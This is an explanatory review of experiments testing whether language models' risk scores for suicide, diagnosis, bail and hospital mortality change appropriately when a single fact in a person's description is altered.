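# Stability of language model risk judgements when a person's history or circumstances change

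## Risk scores from language models and what stability means

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. The whole text given to the model, called the prompt, can describe a person and ask about their future, such as whether a man will attempt suicide within the year, a patient will be back in hospital within a month, or a borrower will default. The model's answer is a risk score, which is a number, rating or category for how likely the person is to suffer or cause some harm. A short written description of a real or invented person, used as a test case, is called a vignette.

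Scoring people for risk is much older than language models. Prison staff in England and Wales have HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, which uses a prisoner's age and past behaviour in custody to estimate the number of violent incidents to expect over the next year. Cardiologists use equations such as SCORE2, which take a fixed list of facts and always produce the same number from the same facts. *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review from January 2026, explains that a language model instead generates its answer one word fragment at a time, by probability. Every word of the prompt can affect that answer, including a hobby or a turn of phrase that an equation would not take as input. Nobody has specified how much a past arrest or a lost job should count towards a language model's score, so the usual way to find out is to change something in the description and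 see how the score changes.

### Three ways of getting a score

The simplest way to get a risk score from a language model is to ask for a number. *REACT-LLM* (2025), a set of hospital prediction tasks for testing models, includes a prompt that lists a patient's measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care and asks for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The model is told to reply with only the number. It is also told that it is not a medical professional but must make a prediction anyway, presumably because models otherwise tend to decline or hedge.

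Another way to get a risk score is to have the model choose from a fixed set of answers, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10, or low, medium and high. These answers are easy to compare but fairly coarse, since a person's risk can rise a good deal without crossing into the next category.

It is also possible to ignore the written answer altogether. Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next, and researchers can read those probabilities directly. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, did this with American census records. Their prompt described a person and asked whether the person's income was below or above $50,000, with the options labelled A and B. The score is the probability of one letter divided by the probability of both:

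score = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If a model gives a probability of 0.30 to A, 0.50 to B and the remaining 0.20 to other fragments, the score for A is 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375. Models often favour an option because of its position in the list, so the team averaged the scores from both orders. The method works with models that researchers run on their own computers, but it works with a company-hosted model only if the company reveals these probabilities.

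The choice between these methods affects the scores themselves. Cruz and his co-authors gave 17 models, all since superseded, the same records and asked for each judgement both as a lettered choice and as a number. With the lettered choice, models with extra training in following instructions often produced scores near 0 or 1. Asking for a number gave less extreme scores, and the choice of method also affected accuracy. A score of 0.98 has almost no room to rise, so the same model could look sensitive to a damaging fact under one method and insensitive to it under the other.

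Written answers also involve chance, because the program normally picks each word fragment at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the program always picks the most probable fragment. This reduces chance but does not always remove it, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which fragment ranks first when two are almost equally probable. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, a November 2025 study of suicide risk assessment, found that temperature and prompt style both significantly affect reliability.

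The model version, meaning the particular release that produces the score, can also change. Some users keep the same version for as long as they choose. The Ministry of Justice's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search*, a British government record from October 2025, names the exact release behind a probation search tool and commits the ministry to keeping it until officials decide on a change. However, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) warn in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* that systems in service may rely on models that their operators swap or update frequently.

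### Where such scoring is in use

There are few well-documented cases of language models scoring people in live use, and in the best-described ones the model does a narrower task than producing the score. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that two emergency departments at UC San Diego began using on 1 May 2024. A conventional statistical model scores each patient every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alarm without any check by the language model. Between 0.5 and 0.75, where the score is least certain, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms, and separate calculators turn what it finds into a ranked list of diagnoses. The alarm then sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five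 and the notes point to a bacterial infection. The language model never produces a risk score, but if it read the same notes differently, that could change whether a nurse gets an alert. In a test on past cases, the language model caught 34.4% of sepsis cases when it worked from the notes alone, compared with 72.1% for the combined system.

A related approach uses the model to fill in the inputs to an existing risk formula. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (July 2026) tested this on real clinical documents. With a formula, the correct score exists independently of the model, but there is no such score when someone asks a model for its own estimate.

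In March 2025, about 1,000 people a day in British probation work were using the Ministry of Justice tool, partly to gather information for risk assessments. It scores case notes for relevance to a search and does not score the offender. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) announced a feature that comes closer to judging a person. Automated monitoring flags conversations that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, and trained staff review each one. A friend or relative the user has nominated may then receive a message. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor is a language model or whether it produces a number.

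The closest example of direct scoring at scale is so far only alleged. In *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc*, two job applicants claim that the hiring company Eightfold runs applicants' data through its own large language model and ranks them from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone looks at their applications. The applicants filed suit on 20 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). A low score for likely success implies a high risk of failure, so the same questions about stability apply.

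Other work is still at the testing stage. *LendNova* (2026) presents language models that assess credit risk directly from credit bureau data. For *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026), Vowels, Vohra and colleagues surveyed 180 people who had experienced suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse, turned their answers into vignettes, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet rate the vignettes. Both models are now old, and the researchers call for rigorous validation before anyone considers clinical use. Nearly all the evidence on stability comes from vignettes like these.

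### Four requirements under one word

People who want a stable risk score may want any of four things:

1. The same text gets the same score.
2. Harmless edits leave the score alone.
3. Relevant facts move it.
4. Relevant facts move it in the right direction.

A model can easily satisfy some of these requirements by accident. One that answers 5 out of 10 for everybody gives the same score when a question is repeated or reworded. Because its score never changes, it also passes a direction test, which checks that a fact known to make a case worse never lowers the risk score. It fails only the test of whether relevant facts change the score at all, but that failure makes it useless. A nurse with forty patients and time to visit five couldn't use its scores to decide whom to visit.

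Comparing scores with real outcomes may not expose such a model either. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, among the people who receive a score of *r*, a share *r* have the outcome. Cruz and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the population average meets this condition by definition. If 8 in 100 patients return to hospital within a month, a model that gives every patient a score of 0.08 is calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which patients will return.

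A change in a risk score is warranted if the altered fact justifies it. It is a fault only if it is unwarranted, meaning that it follows an edit that should make no difference.

### One case, four edits

Suppose an invented vignette describes a divorced 41-year-old electrician who has slept badly for a month and has told his doctor that he sometimes sees no point in going on. The prompt asks a language model to rate his risk of attempting suicide in the next twelve months from 0 to 10, and the model answers 4.

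If a model gives a text a risk score of 4, it should give the same text a 4 again. At a temperature above zero, though, ten runs might produce one 3, seven 4s and two 5s. Any two of those runs would differ by a little over half a point on average. This variation between runs of the same model on the same text is called the noise floor. Because of it, someone who ran the original and an edited version once each, and saw the score rise from 4 to 5, would learn almost nothing about the effect of the edit. Panda and colleagues ran every prompt five times and compared averages, which reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, two five-run averages for identical text will still typically differ by about half a point.

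Researchers can also reword the description, so that "has slept badly for a month" becomes "has had poor sleep for the past four weeks". Nothing about the man has changed, so the score should stay at 4, give or take the noise floor, and a jump to 6 would be unwarranted. A fair rewording must preserve the facts, and replacing "sees no point in going on" with "feels a bit low" would change them. The strictest kind of rewording is a matched paraphrase, which keeps the meaning and alters about as many words as the change of fact it is compared with. This lets researchers separate the effect of changing the fact from the effect of changing the wording.

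The score should also stay the same if the description adds that the man keeps tropical fish. For the same purpose, Panda and her co-authors added details such as eye colour, pet preference and a liking for chocolate to descriptions of invented psychiatric patients. Their list also includes annual charitable giving, which suggests something about income and is less obviously irrelevant than eye colour. Some hobbies are relevant to risk too. If the man plays football with friends every Thursday, a small fall in the score would be defensible, because the expert guidance that OpenAI cites counts social connection among the most important protections against suicide. Test designers therefore have to decide which details are irrelevant before they look at the scores.

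The final edit adds to the original description that he attempted suicide three years ago. This is a single-fact change, meaning that it alters one stated fact about the person and leaves the rest of the description as it was. The score should rise by more than the noise floor. A 6 and a 7 are both defensible, and there is no official figure. If the score stayed at 4, the model would have given no weight to a serious warning sign. A fall to 3 would be worse, but in a study that recorded only the size of the change, it would count the same as a rise to 5.

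The form of the answer can also hide a warranted change. If the model had to choose between low, medium and high, and medium covered scores from 4 to 6, a rise from 4 to 6 would leave the answer at medium. Many studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's categorical answer differs before and after an edit, and this case would not count as a flip.

A new model version can change the scores even when the text stays the same. Suppose the old version gives the electrician 4 without the previous attempt and 7 with it. If the new version gives 5 and 8, that is a level shift, because both scores have moved by a similar amount and the attempt still adds three points. If the new version gives 4 and 5, that is a weight shift, because the attempt now adds only one point. A clinic that calls in everyone at 7 or above would then stop calling him, and it would not have detected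 the change if it had tested the new version only on patients with no previous attempt.

### An edit people disagree about

Suppose the new fact is instead that the electrician lost his home last month. Should the score rise?

Part of the disagreement is about prediction. A fact is predictively relevant if the outcome is more common, or less common, among people for whom it is true than among people who match them on everything else in the description. In symbols, P(outcome | description, fact) differs from P(outcome | description). How much a fact adds depends on the rest of the description. Losing a home may add a lot of predictive information to a vignette that mentions no money trouble, and much less to one that already includes debts and an eviction notice. In principle, data can settle whether a fact is predictively relevant. Vowels and colleagues note that widely used suicide scales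 may leave out economic instability and recent life changes, and they regard the omission as a weakness. On their view, a score that ignored the lost home would leave out relevant information.

The other part is whether it is fair to let the fact count in a particular decision. That depends on what the score is for. A higher suicide score might lead a crisis team to phone the man, while a higher reoffending score, based on the same loss of his home, might keep him in custody. Someone can accept that homelessness predicts reoffending and still hold that a court should not lock people up for longer because they are poor. Better prediction does not resolve that objection, and Cruz and colleagues caution that calibration reveals little about the impact a score might have in use.

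Researchers' study designs reflect their own views about which facts should change a risk score. Panda and colleagues list race, sexual orientation, employment and socioeconomic status among fifteen "clinically relevant" features, alongside diagnosis and a depression rating. Other researchers would treat any response to race as bias. The label is easy enough to defend for employment, but hard to defend for race without explaining what race is standing in for. An experiment can show that losing a home raised the electrician's score from 4 to 6, but to call that change warranted, a researcher must also judge what losing a home predicts and whether the decision at hand may use it.

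## Experiments that change one fact in a person's history or means

In August 2023, Shinan-Altman, Elyoseph and Levkovich tested how a history of depression and access to weapons affect ChatGPT's suicide risk ratings (*The impact of history of depression and access to weapons*, 2024). They used a single vignette about Jane, a 37-year-old woman who is single and childless and lives alone. Her father died two years ago, she is about to lose her job, and her boyfriend has just left her. She sleeps badly, feels worthless, thinks it would be better if she were gone, and hasn't talked to anyone about it.

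The team added two sentences to this story, one stating whether Jane had a history of major depression and the other whether she had access to weapons. In half of the versions Jane became John, and her boyfriend became a girlfriend.

The researchers used a factorial design, which tests every combination of the facts being varied. Three facts with two possible values each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The team gave each version ten times to ChatGPT-3.5 and ten times to ChatGPT-4, opening a new browser tab each time, for 80 runs per model and 160 in all. This design is efficient because every run helps to estimate the effect of every fact. For example, the researchers can measure the effect of weapons on each model's answers by comparing the 40 runs in which Jane or John has access to weapons with the 40 in which they don't. Each set of 40 has equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers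 of people with and without a history of depression.

In each prompt, the model was told to answer as a psychologist who specialises in suicide risk would. It rated how likely the person was to have suicidal thoughts, attempt suicide, make a serious attempt, and die as a result, each on a scale from 0 (very slight) to 7 (very high).

| Fact | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| History of depression | Raised every rating except suicidal thoughts | Raised all four ratings |
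| Access to weapons | Raised only the rating for a suicide attempt | Raised all four ratings |
| Gender | No difference | No difference |
| Depression and weapons together | No interaction | Interaction on all four ratings |

The paper shows average ratings only in charts. Its text reports F-values, which compare the difference between groups of runs with the variation inside each group. With 40 runs in each group, F-values can be converted into the number of standard deviations between the two averages, which is easier to interpret. Access to weapons raised ChatGPT-4's ratings by roughly 1.4 to 2.4 standard deviations, depending on the question, which is a large effect. In ChatGPT-3.5, weapons access had one significant effect, of about half a standard deviation. Where a history of depression had an effect, it was between 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations.

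### The interaction in ChatGPT-4

Two facts interact if the effect of one depends on the other. For depression and weapons, the calculation is:

interaction = (both − weapons only) − (depression only − neither)

The interaction is zero if the effects of depression and access to weapons simply add up. They didn't in ChatGPT-4, which gave high ratings to anyone with access to weapons, whatever their history, but to people without weapons only if they had a history of depression. Suppose the model gave a rating of 3 with neither fact, 5 with depression alone, 6 with weapons alone and 6 with both. Depression would then add two points for someone without weapons and nothing for someone with them, an interaction of −2.

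The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT-4 had a more nuanced understanding of suicide risk than ChatGPT-3.5, but the scale could also explain it. If weapons alone bring the rating to 6, depression can't add another two points, because the scale stops at 7. ChatGPT-4's ratings were higher than ChatGPT-3.5's on all four questions, so they had less room to rise. A milder vignette would help to separate the two explanations. The direction of the interaction also doesn't quite fit the researchers' interpretation. A psychiatrist who thinks a gun is especially dangerous for a depressed patient would expect the two facts together to raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they raised ChatGPT-4's rating by less.

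The rise in ChatGPT-4's rating for suicidal thoughts is also hard to interpret. The team chose weapons as an external fact that can turn a thought into an act, which is a reason to expect a gun to raise the rating for death a lot and the rating for thoughts only a little. The paper cites research suggesting that gun ownership may go along with psychological vulnerability, which could justify the rise. But a model that raised all its risk ratings whenever weapons came up would produce the same pattern. The team also asked all four questions in the same chat, so the answers are not independent evidence.

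### Eighty runs about one person

Most of the reported effects have p-values below 0.001, so the differences would probably appear again if someone gave the same eight texts to the same model. The tests don't establish that access to weapons would raise the rating of a retired farmer or a teenager, because the 80 runs all used one story rather than stories about different people.

More runs can't fix this. Suppose researchers measure the effect of weapons on V different vignettes, with R pairs of runs for each, and average the results. The uncertainty in that average is roughly:

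variance = A / V + B / (V × R)

Here A is how much the true effect varies from one vignette to another, and B is the noise in a single pair of runs. Increasing R reduces only the second term. If A and B are both 1, forty pairs of runs give a standard error of about 1.01 points when they all use the same vignette and about 0.22 when each uses a different one. A can't be estimated from a single vignette, so the significance tests in effect leave it out.

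Another drawback of F-values is that they depend on how much the model's ratings vary between runs. If a model gave the same rating on every run, even a one-point difference between conditions would produce an infinite F-value. One reviewer, whose comments appear in PeerJ's *Review History*, called ignoring the role of temperature a methodological flaw. The team had used ChatGPT's ordinary interface, where users can't set the temperature.

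The same reviewer's more basic objection was that a model that rated everyone as high risk whenever a risk factor appeared would look very sensitive but raise many false alarms. In the published paper, the team acknowledges that it did not measure accuracy and relies on an earlier experiment by two of the paper's authors. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* summarises that experiment, in which ChatGPT-4's ratings for suicide attempts were similar to those of mental health professionals and ChatGPT-3.5's were too low. This is some reassurance about the overall level of ChatGPT-4's ratings, but the vignettes in that experiment varied how much the person felt like a burden and felt they belonged, so the professionals' answers can't show how many points a gun should add.

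The team also didn't test a matched paraphrase or an added inconsequential sentence, such as "Jane has no history of asthma", so it is unclear how much any edit of similar size would have changed the ratings. "Jane has access to weapons" and "Jane has no access to weapons" differ by one word. The wording alone is unlikely to explain a shift of two standard deviations, but it might well explain the half-deviation effect in ChatGPT-3.5.

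### Stating an absence and leaving a fact out

A vignette that says Jane has no access to weapons is different from one that doesn't mention weapons. In the second case, anyone estimating her risk has to allow for the possibility that she has a gun. Let p be the probability that she does, given everything else in the story. A consistent forecaster's estimate would then be:

risk(not mentioned) = p × risk(has access) + (1 − p) × risk(has no access)

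Suppose a text doesn't mention weapons, and a forecaster assigns probability p to the person having access to them. Adding "has access to weapons" should then change the risk estimate by only (1 − p) times the difference between the estimates for "has access" and "has no access". The change is 70% of that difference if p is 0.3, but only 10% if p is 0.9, because the forecaster already considered access likely.

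Language models might not follow this formula. In a clinical note, "no access to weapons" suggests that somebody was worried enough to ask, so it could raise the score compared with a note that doesn't mention weapons. But stating the absence keeps both versions almost the same length and mentions weapons in both, so a model that reacted only to the word "weapons" would give them the same rating. The best test would include all three versions (access, no access and no mention), but the weapons experiment didn't include the last one.

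In a companion experiment run in July and August 2023, the same researchers did compare stating a fact with leaving it out. *Integrating Previous Suicide Attempts, Gender, and Age Into Suicide Risk Assessment* (Shinan-Altman, Elyoseph and Levkovich, 2024) used almost the same story about Jane or John, with or without a sentence saying that the person had attempted suicide in the past. It also varied gender and age (37 or 21). There were again eight versions, ten runs of each and 160 runs in all, but the scale went from 1 to 7 and there was no question about death. Changing the age also altered the work history, because a 21-year-old can't plausibly have a degree and ten years in a steady job, so the template allows "a few years" instead.

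Adding the past attempt raised the average rating for a serious attempt from 3.88 to 4.75 in ChatGPT-3.5, and from 3.23 to 3.73 in ChatGPT-4. In ChatGPT-4 it had no significant effect on the rating for a suicide attempt of any kind. According to the paper's introduction, people who have attempted suicide have a suicide risk 30 to 40 times that of the general population. The past attempt should multiply Jane's risk by much less, because the rest of her story already puts her well above average, so the half-point rise in ChatGPT-4 may not be as small as it seems.

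ChatGPT-4's response to the past attempt was about 0.6 standard deviations, much smaller than its response to weapons. However, the weapons experiment compared "has" with "has no", while the past-attempt experiment compared "has" with no mention of an attempt. The second comparison should give a smaller difference even if the two facts matter equally, so these results do not show that the model gave a gun more weight than a suicide attempt.

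The companion paper also gives ChatGPT-4's average rating for a serious attempt in each version, so it is possible to see the single-fact changes separately:

| Person | Past attempt not mentioned | Past attempt added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 21 | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4 |
| Woman, 37 | 2.8 | 4.2 | +1.4 |
| Man, 21 | 4.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| Man, 37 | 3.1 | 3.8 | +0.7 |

The past attempt added 0.5 points on average, but 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, a statistically significant interaction between gender and history. For the 21-year-old man, the rating fell. This would be alarming if it held up, but his ratings with and without the attempt are each averages of only ten runs. Judging by the spread the paper reports, two such averages would typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance, so the fall may well be noise.

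The two experiments gave different results for gender. In the weapons experiment, neither model's ratings differed between Jane and John, and the team combined the results for both. In the companion experiment, ChatGPT-4 rated men higher on all three questions. Its average rating for a suicide attempt was 4.70 for men and 4.15 for women, even though more women than men report having attempted suicide, according to the paper. The weapons experiment therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT-4 ignored gender in general. Weapons and depression may have pushed many of its ratings so high that there was little room for a gender difference.

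The two experiments also differ in which model gave higher ratings. ChatGPT-4's ratings were higher than ChatGPT-3.5's on every question in the weapons experiment, but lower on every question in the companion experiment. The researchers interpret the first result as a sign that ChatGPT-4 is more cautious. However, the same team ran both experiments within weeks of each other, using nearly the same story. Differences in the added sentences, differences in the bottom of the rating scale, or an update to the models could each have contributed to the reversal. The two papers don't show which of these did, and later comparisons of model versions need to hold all three constant.

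### Adding a traumatic event

A later experiment tested more models and compared them with people. Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, used two vignettes, one about an adult with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one about an adult with a substance use disorder. They added either a serious car accident, a sexual assault by a co-worker, or no trauma. The text made clear that the trauma happened after the person's symptoms had begun, and it didn't describe the symptoms needed to diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The experiment measured diagnosis rather than risk of harm, but its design is close to that of the Jane experiments.

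In January 2025, the team ran each of eight sets of vignettes 20 times on ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3. It asked the models to rate the likelihood of several diagnoses from 1 to 7, and then to give a single main diagnosis. For the person with OCD, ChatGPT's average rating for PTSD was 1.00 without trauma, 3.33 with the car accident and 5.13 with the sexual assault. Gemini's averages, in the same order, were 1.00, 5.15 and 6.00. Across all models and both cases, trauma raised the average PTSD rating by between 2.33 and 5 points.

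The main diagnosis hardly changed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude picked the correct one every time. Llama went wrong mainly when the person with OCD had been sexually assaulted, choosing PTSD in 37.5% of those runs. The trauma did change the other three models' ratings substantially, which a study that recorded only the main diagnosis would have missed.

The researchers count any rise in the PTSD rating as bias. That is too strict, because PTSD requires a traumatic event. A rating of 1 is right for someone with no trauma, and learning of an assault makes the diagnosis at least possible. A rise to 2 or 3 seems warranted, but a 6 is harder to defend when the described symptoms don't support the diagnosis.

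The 232 mental health professionals who read the same vignettes did no better than the models. When the person with OCD had been sexually assaulted, the professionals rated PTSD at 5.78 on average, compared with 5.65 for the models. They also chose PTSD as the main diagnosis 42% of the time, compared with 9% for the models. Some of the models' answers did not vary, so the researchers could not run their significance test on them. For example, Gemini rated PTSD at exactly 6 in every run where the vignette included a sexual assault. The noise floor in such a case is zero, but only for the one text tested.

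### Changing the person's condition

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) changed the whole mental health condition that a vignette describes. Their paper, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, adapts vignettes from a long-running American survey of public attitudes. The vignettes describe people with symptoms of schizophrenia, depression or alcohol dependence, and one person with ordinary daily troubles. The questions include whether the model would work closely with the person and how likely the person is to be violent. The answers of several models, including GPT-4o, showed significant stigma, especially towards people with schizophrenia and alcohol dependence.

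Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, extended this work at BetterHelp, an online therapy company. They added vignettes about bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis, and a question about violence towards oneself. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 336 prompts per model in each of several set-ups. In the main set-up, the model had to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer.

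Two clinical psychologists drew up categories of stigma, one of which covers claims that a person is dangerous, unpredictable or out of control. Claude Opus 4.5 then marked passages in all the models' reasoning that fitted a category and rated their severity from 1 to 5. On 100 examples that clinicians had also marked, 95.1% of its marks were correct, and it found 91.6% of theirs. Opus was also one of the models under test. It received 18 marks for the daily troubles vignette, against 40 to 58 for other models, and this result would be worth confirming with a judge that isn't assessing its own reasoning.

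Claims that the person was dangerous appeared mostly in the schizophrenia and alcohol dependence vignettes. One model wrote that it would be "unsafe" to work closely with a man who heard voices and believed people were spying on him. His story contains no mention of aggression, and the team gave the passage the highest severity rating. The written reasoning contained far more stigma than the final answers. A model could choose the accepting answer after reasoning that treated the person as a problem, so comparing only the answers would miss that stigma.

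This is weaker evidence about any single fact than the Jane experiments, because the vignettes differ in much more than the condition. The man with schizophrenia has skipped meals, stopped washing regularly and heard voices for six months. The man in the psychosis vignette prays for most of the day, feels at peace and denies hearing an actual voice. Psychosis received fewer marks than schizophrenia, perhaps more because of those details than because of how the models treat psychosis. None of the vignettes includes a named diagnosis, either. A single-fact test could use the daily troubles vignette and add only that John has been diagnosed with schizophrenia.

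Sankar's team also defines a good answer in a way that conflicts with the suicide experiments. It classes "somewhat likely" and "very likely" as stigmatising answers to the question about violence towards oneself. One of its vignettes describes a depressed man who feels worthless and has withdrawn from his family. The team would mark down a model that considers him somewhat likely to harm himself, while Shinan-Altman's team counts it as a success when a model gives a higher rating to someone with a history of depression.

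Sankar's team argues that it can be inappropriate and stigmatising to apply general statistics to a specific person whose description gives no sign of danger. This argument is much weaker for self-harm than for violence towards other people, because depression is a well-established risk factor for self-harm, while the vignettes give no sign of violence. Taken strictly, the argument would rule out most risk scoring, which applies what is known about groups to individuals.

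### Tests on newer models

The weapons experiment and its companion have no known rerun on current models. Both tested versions of ChatGPT from the summer of 2023, which OpenAI has since replaced many times, so they provide little evidence of how much a gun or a past suicide attempt affects the risk judgements of models in use today. They also provide no evidence about job loss, because Jane is about to lose her job in every version of her story. Researchers have varied criminal convictions mainly in simulated bail decisions.

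Two newer studies vary a person's history but measure something other than a risk score. In July 2025, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model (*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 2025). Each message introduced exactly one risk factor, such as a past suicide attempt, a psychiatric hospital stay or a diagnosis of depression. The participants worded each message themselves, so the results, unlike those of the Jane experiments, don't depend on one fixed sentence. They recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed concern or invited the client to keep talking.

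As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further conversation. Its replies also differed depending on which risk factor the client mentioned. A system could therefore give a past suicide attempt the proper weight in a score and still respond badly to the person who disclosed it. The study can't show whether OLMo did this, because the researchers didn't ask OLMo for a score. The number of risk factors also grew with the length of the conversation, so length may explain some of the decline in invitations to keep talking.

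The other study, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), tested 33 much more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in conversations with 200 simulated patients. The patients come from a factorial design with 122 variables, including previous risk, trauma and protective factors. Even if each variable had only two values, covering every combination would take about 5 × 10³⁶ patients, so the 200 are a tiny sample, and many facts differ from one patient to the next. Estimating the effect of one fact would require a statistical model that separates it from the other 121, and 200 patients are few for that.

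The main results measure how well the chatbots conduct the conversation, not how high they rate the patient's risk. The average score was 96.81 out of 100 when the risk was low and 96.38 when it was imminent, so the quality of the conversations hardly depended on severity. The team keeps its prompts and transcripts private so that developers can't train their models on them. Without them, outsiders can't take one of the 200 patients, remove a past suicide attempt and run the conversation again.

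## Tests of whether a worse record ever lowers the risk

Many single-fact experiments are hard to judge because nobody knows how many points a gun or a past suicide attempt should add to a risk score. A direction test avoids this problem by checking only whether the score goes up or down. A researcher who doesn't know a defendant's true chance of reoffending can still say that one more crime on his record, with everything else the same, shouldn't make him look safer.

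Software engineers call the general approach metamorphic testing. It suits programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks for that effect. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank's credit-screening program. If the program refuses someone a loan and that person's income then falls, it should still refuse.

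To state the rule formally, suppose that A and B are two records with the same list of facts, each coded so that a higher number is worse. Then:

if bᵢ ≥ aᵢ for every fact i, and bⱼ > aⱼ for at least one fact j, then risk(B) ≥ risk(A)

If two scores break this rule, at least one is wrong, but the test can't identify which. The rule covers only some pairs of people. It can't rank a 20-year-old with one conviction against a 50-year-old with three, because youth and convictions both raise the risk of reoffending.

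Noise can also make a worse record appear to lower the risk. If a fact had no effect on a model's scores, but the scores varied slightly from run to run, about half of all comparisons would show a fall. Averaging several runs helps, and so does recording the size of each fall, max(0, risk(A) − risk(B)), which is zero unless the worse record, B, gets the lower score. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) develops measures like this for a wider set of logical rules.

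### The bail experiment

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports a direction test of bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The test used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The prompt gave each defendant's sex, age and current charge, whether that charge was a felony or a lesser offence, and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. The model had to reason about the case and then answer yes or no to bail.

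For each of 1,560 defendants, the team created five milder and five more serious versions of the record. Each version changed one or two facts, for example by adding prior crimes or replacing a murder charge with a small theft charge. Age and sex stayed the same.

At temperature zero, the team found violations for 78 defendants, or 5%. The paper's main text describes these as cases where the model dropped a refusal of bail when the record got worse. But the appendix shows that the count is broader and that most violations were mild. The model sometimes said it was undecided or left the matter to the judge, despite its instructions, and the team counted a move from "no" to "undecided" on a worse record as a violation.

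| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a violation | 78 (5.00%) | 21 (1.35%) |
| Bail refused, then granted | 3 | 1 |
| Bail granted, then refused | 7 | 1 |
| Remainder, involving an undecided answer | 68 | 19 |

A change from granting bail to refusing it breaks the rule only if the record became milder, so the seven cases in that row presumably come from the milder versions. That leaves three defendants in 1,560 who would have been granted bail instead of refused it if their record had been worse. Fluri and colleagues argue that even one such defendant would be unacceptable in a real court.

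The 5% is the share of defendants with at least one violation. Each defendant whom the model first refused bail had five versions that were more serious, which gave five chances for a violation. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a violation, the share of defendants with at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The model therefore probably moved in the wrong direction in only about 1% of comparisons.

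The higher temperature produced fewer violations, which is odd because more randomness in the answers should put more pairs out of order. The paper doesn't explain this. Most of the drop came from undecided answers, which fell from 68 to 19, so the drop may have more to do with how often the model avoided deciding than with how it weighed crimes. At temperature zero, the model also follows a single line of reasoning, and changing one word near the start can lead it to a different conclusion every time.

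Another possible explanation is that the improvement came from combining several runs at a temperature of 0.5, and not from the temperature itself. The team combined runs in its forecasting tests, but the paper doesn't say whether it did so for bail. If a stray answer has a 10% chance of appearing in one run, it has only a 2.8% chance of appearing in most of three runs.

In the same paper, Fluri and colleagues found far more violations when they asked models to forecast future events. One test had 50 questions about quantities that can only move one way, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2028, 2032 and later years. GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts were strongly out of order on 42% of the questions, and GPT-4's on 16%. They suggest that the bail prompts produced fewer violations because they contained so few facts that the model could easily apply a simple and mostly consistent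 rule.

The answer format probably mattered too. The Everest questions required numerical answers, so any decrease was visible, whereas a yes-or-no answer on bail could hide a small one.

### Tests on hospital notes

Tests using hospital patients' notes support the idea that models are more consistent when they have fewer facts to consider. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) took the admission notes of 1,001 intensive care patients and changed one vital sign at a time, for example by raising a normal heart rate of 89 to 120. It then compared eight language models' estimates of the probability that the patient would die in hospital before and after each change. The models included GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B.

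With the full notes, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction in 67.1% of comparisons, averaged over the eight models. With short templates that contained only the patient's demographics and vital signs, the figure was 87.9%. Random changes in predicted risk would score about 50%. The team attributes the lower score for full notes to their other information, which dilutes the effect of the vital signs.

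These errors almost disappear in the averages. When the researchers grouped the changes by severity and averaged the predictions, the predicted risk from most models rose steadily as patients got worse. Suppose a faster heart rate raises the predicted risk by three points for two thirds of patients and lowers it by three points for the rest. The average still rises by one point, although the prediction moved the wrong way for a third of patients. A test of direction therefore needs to report individual cases.

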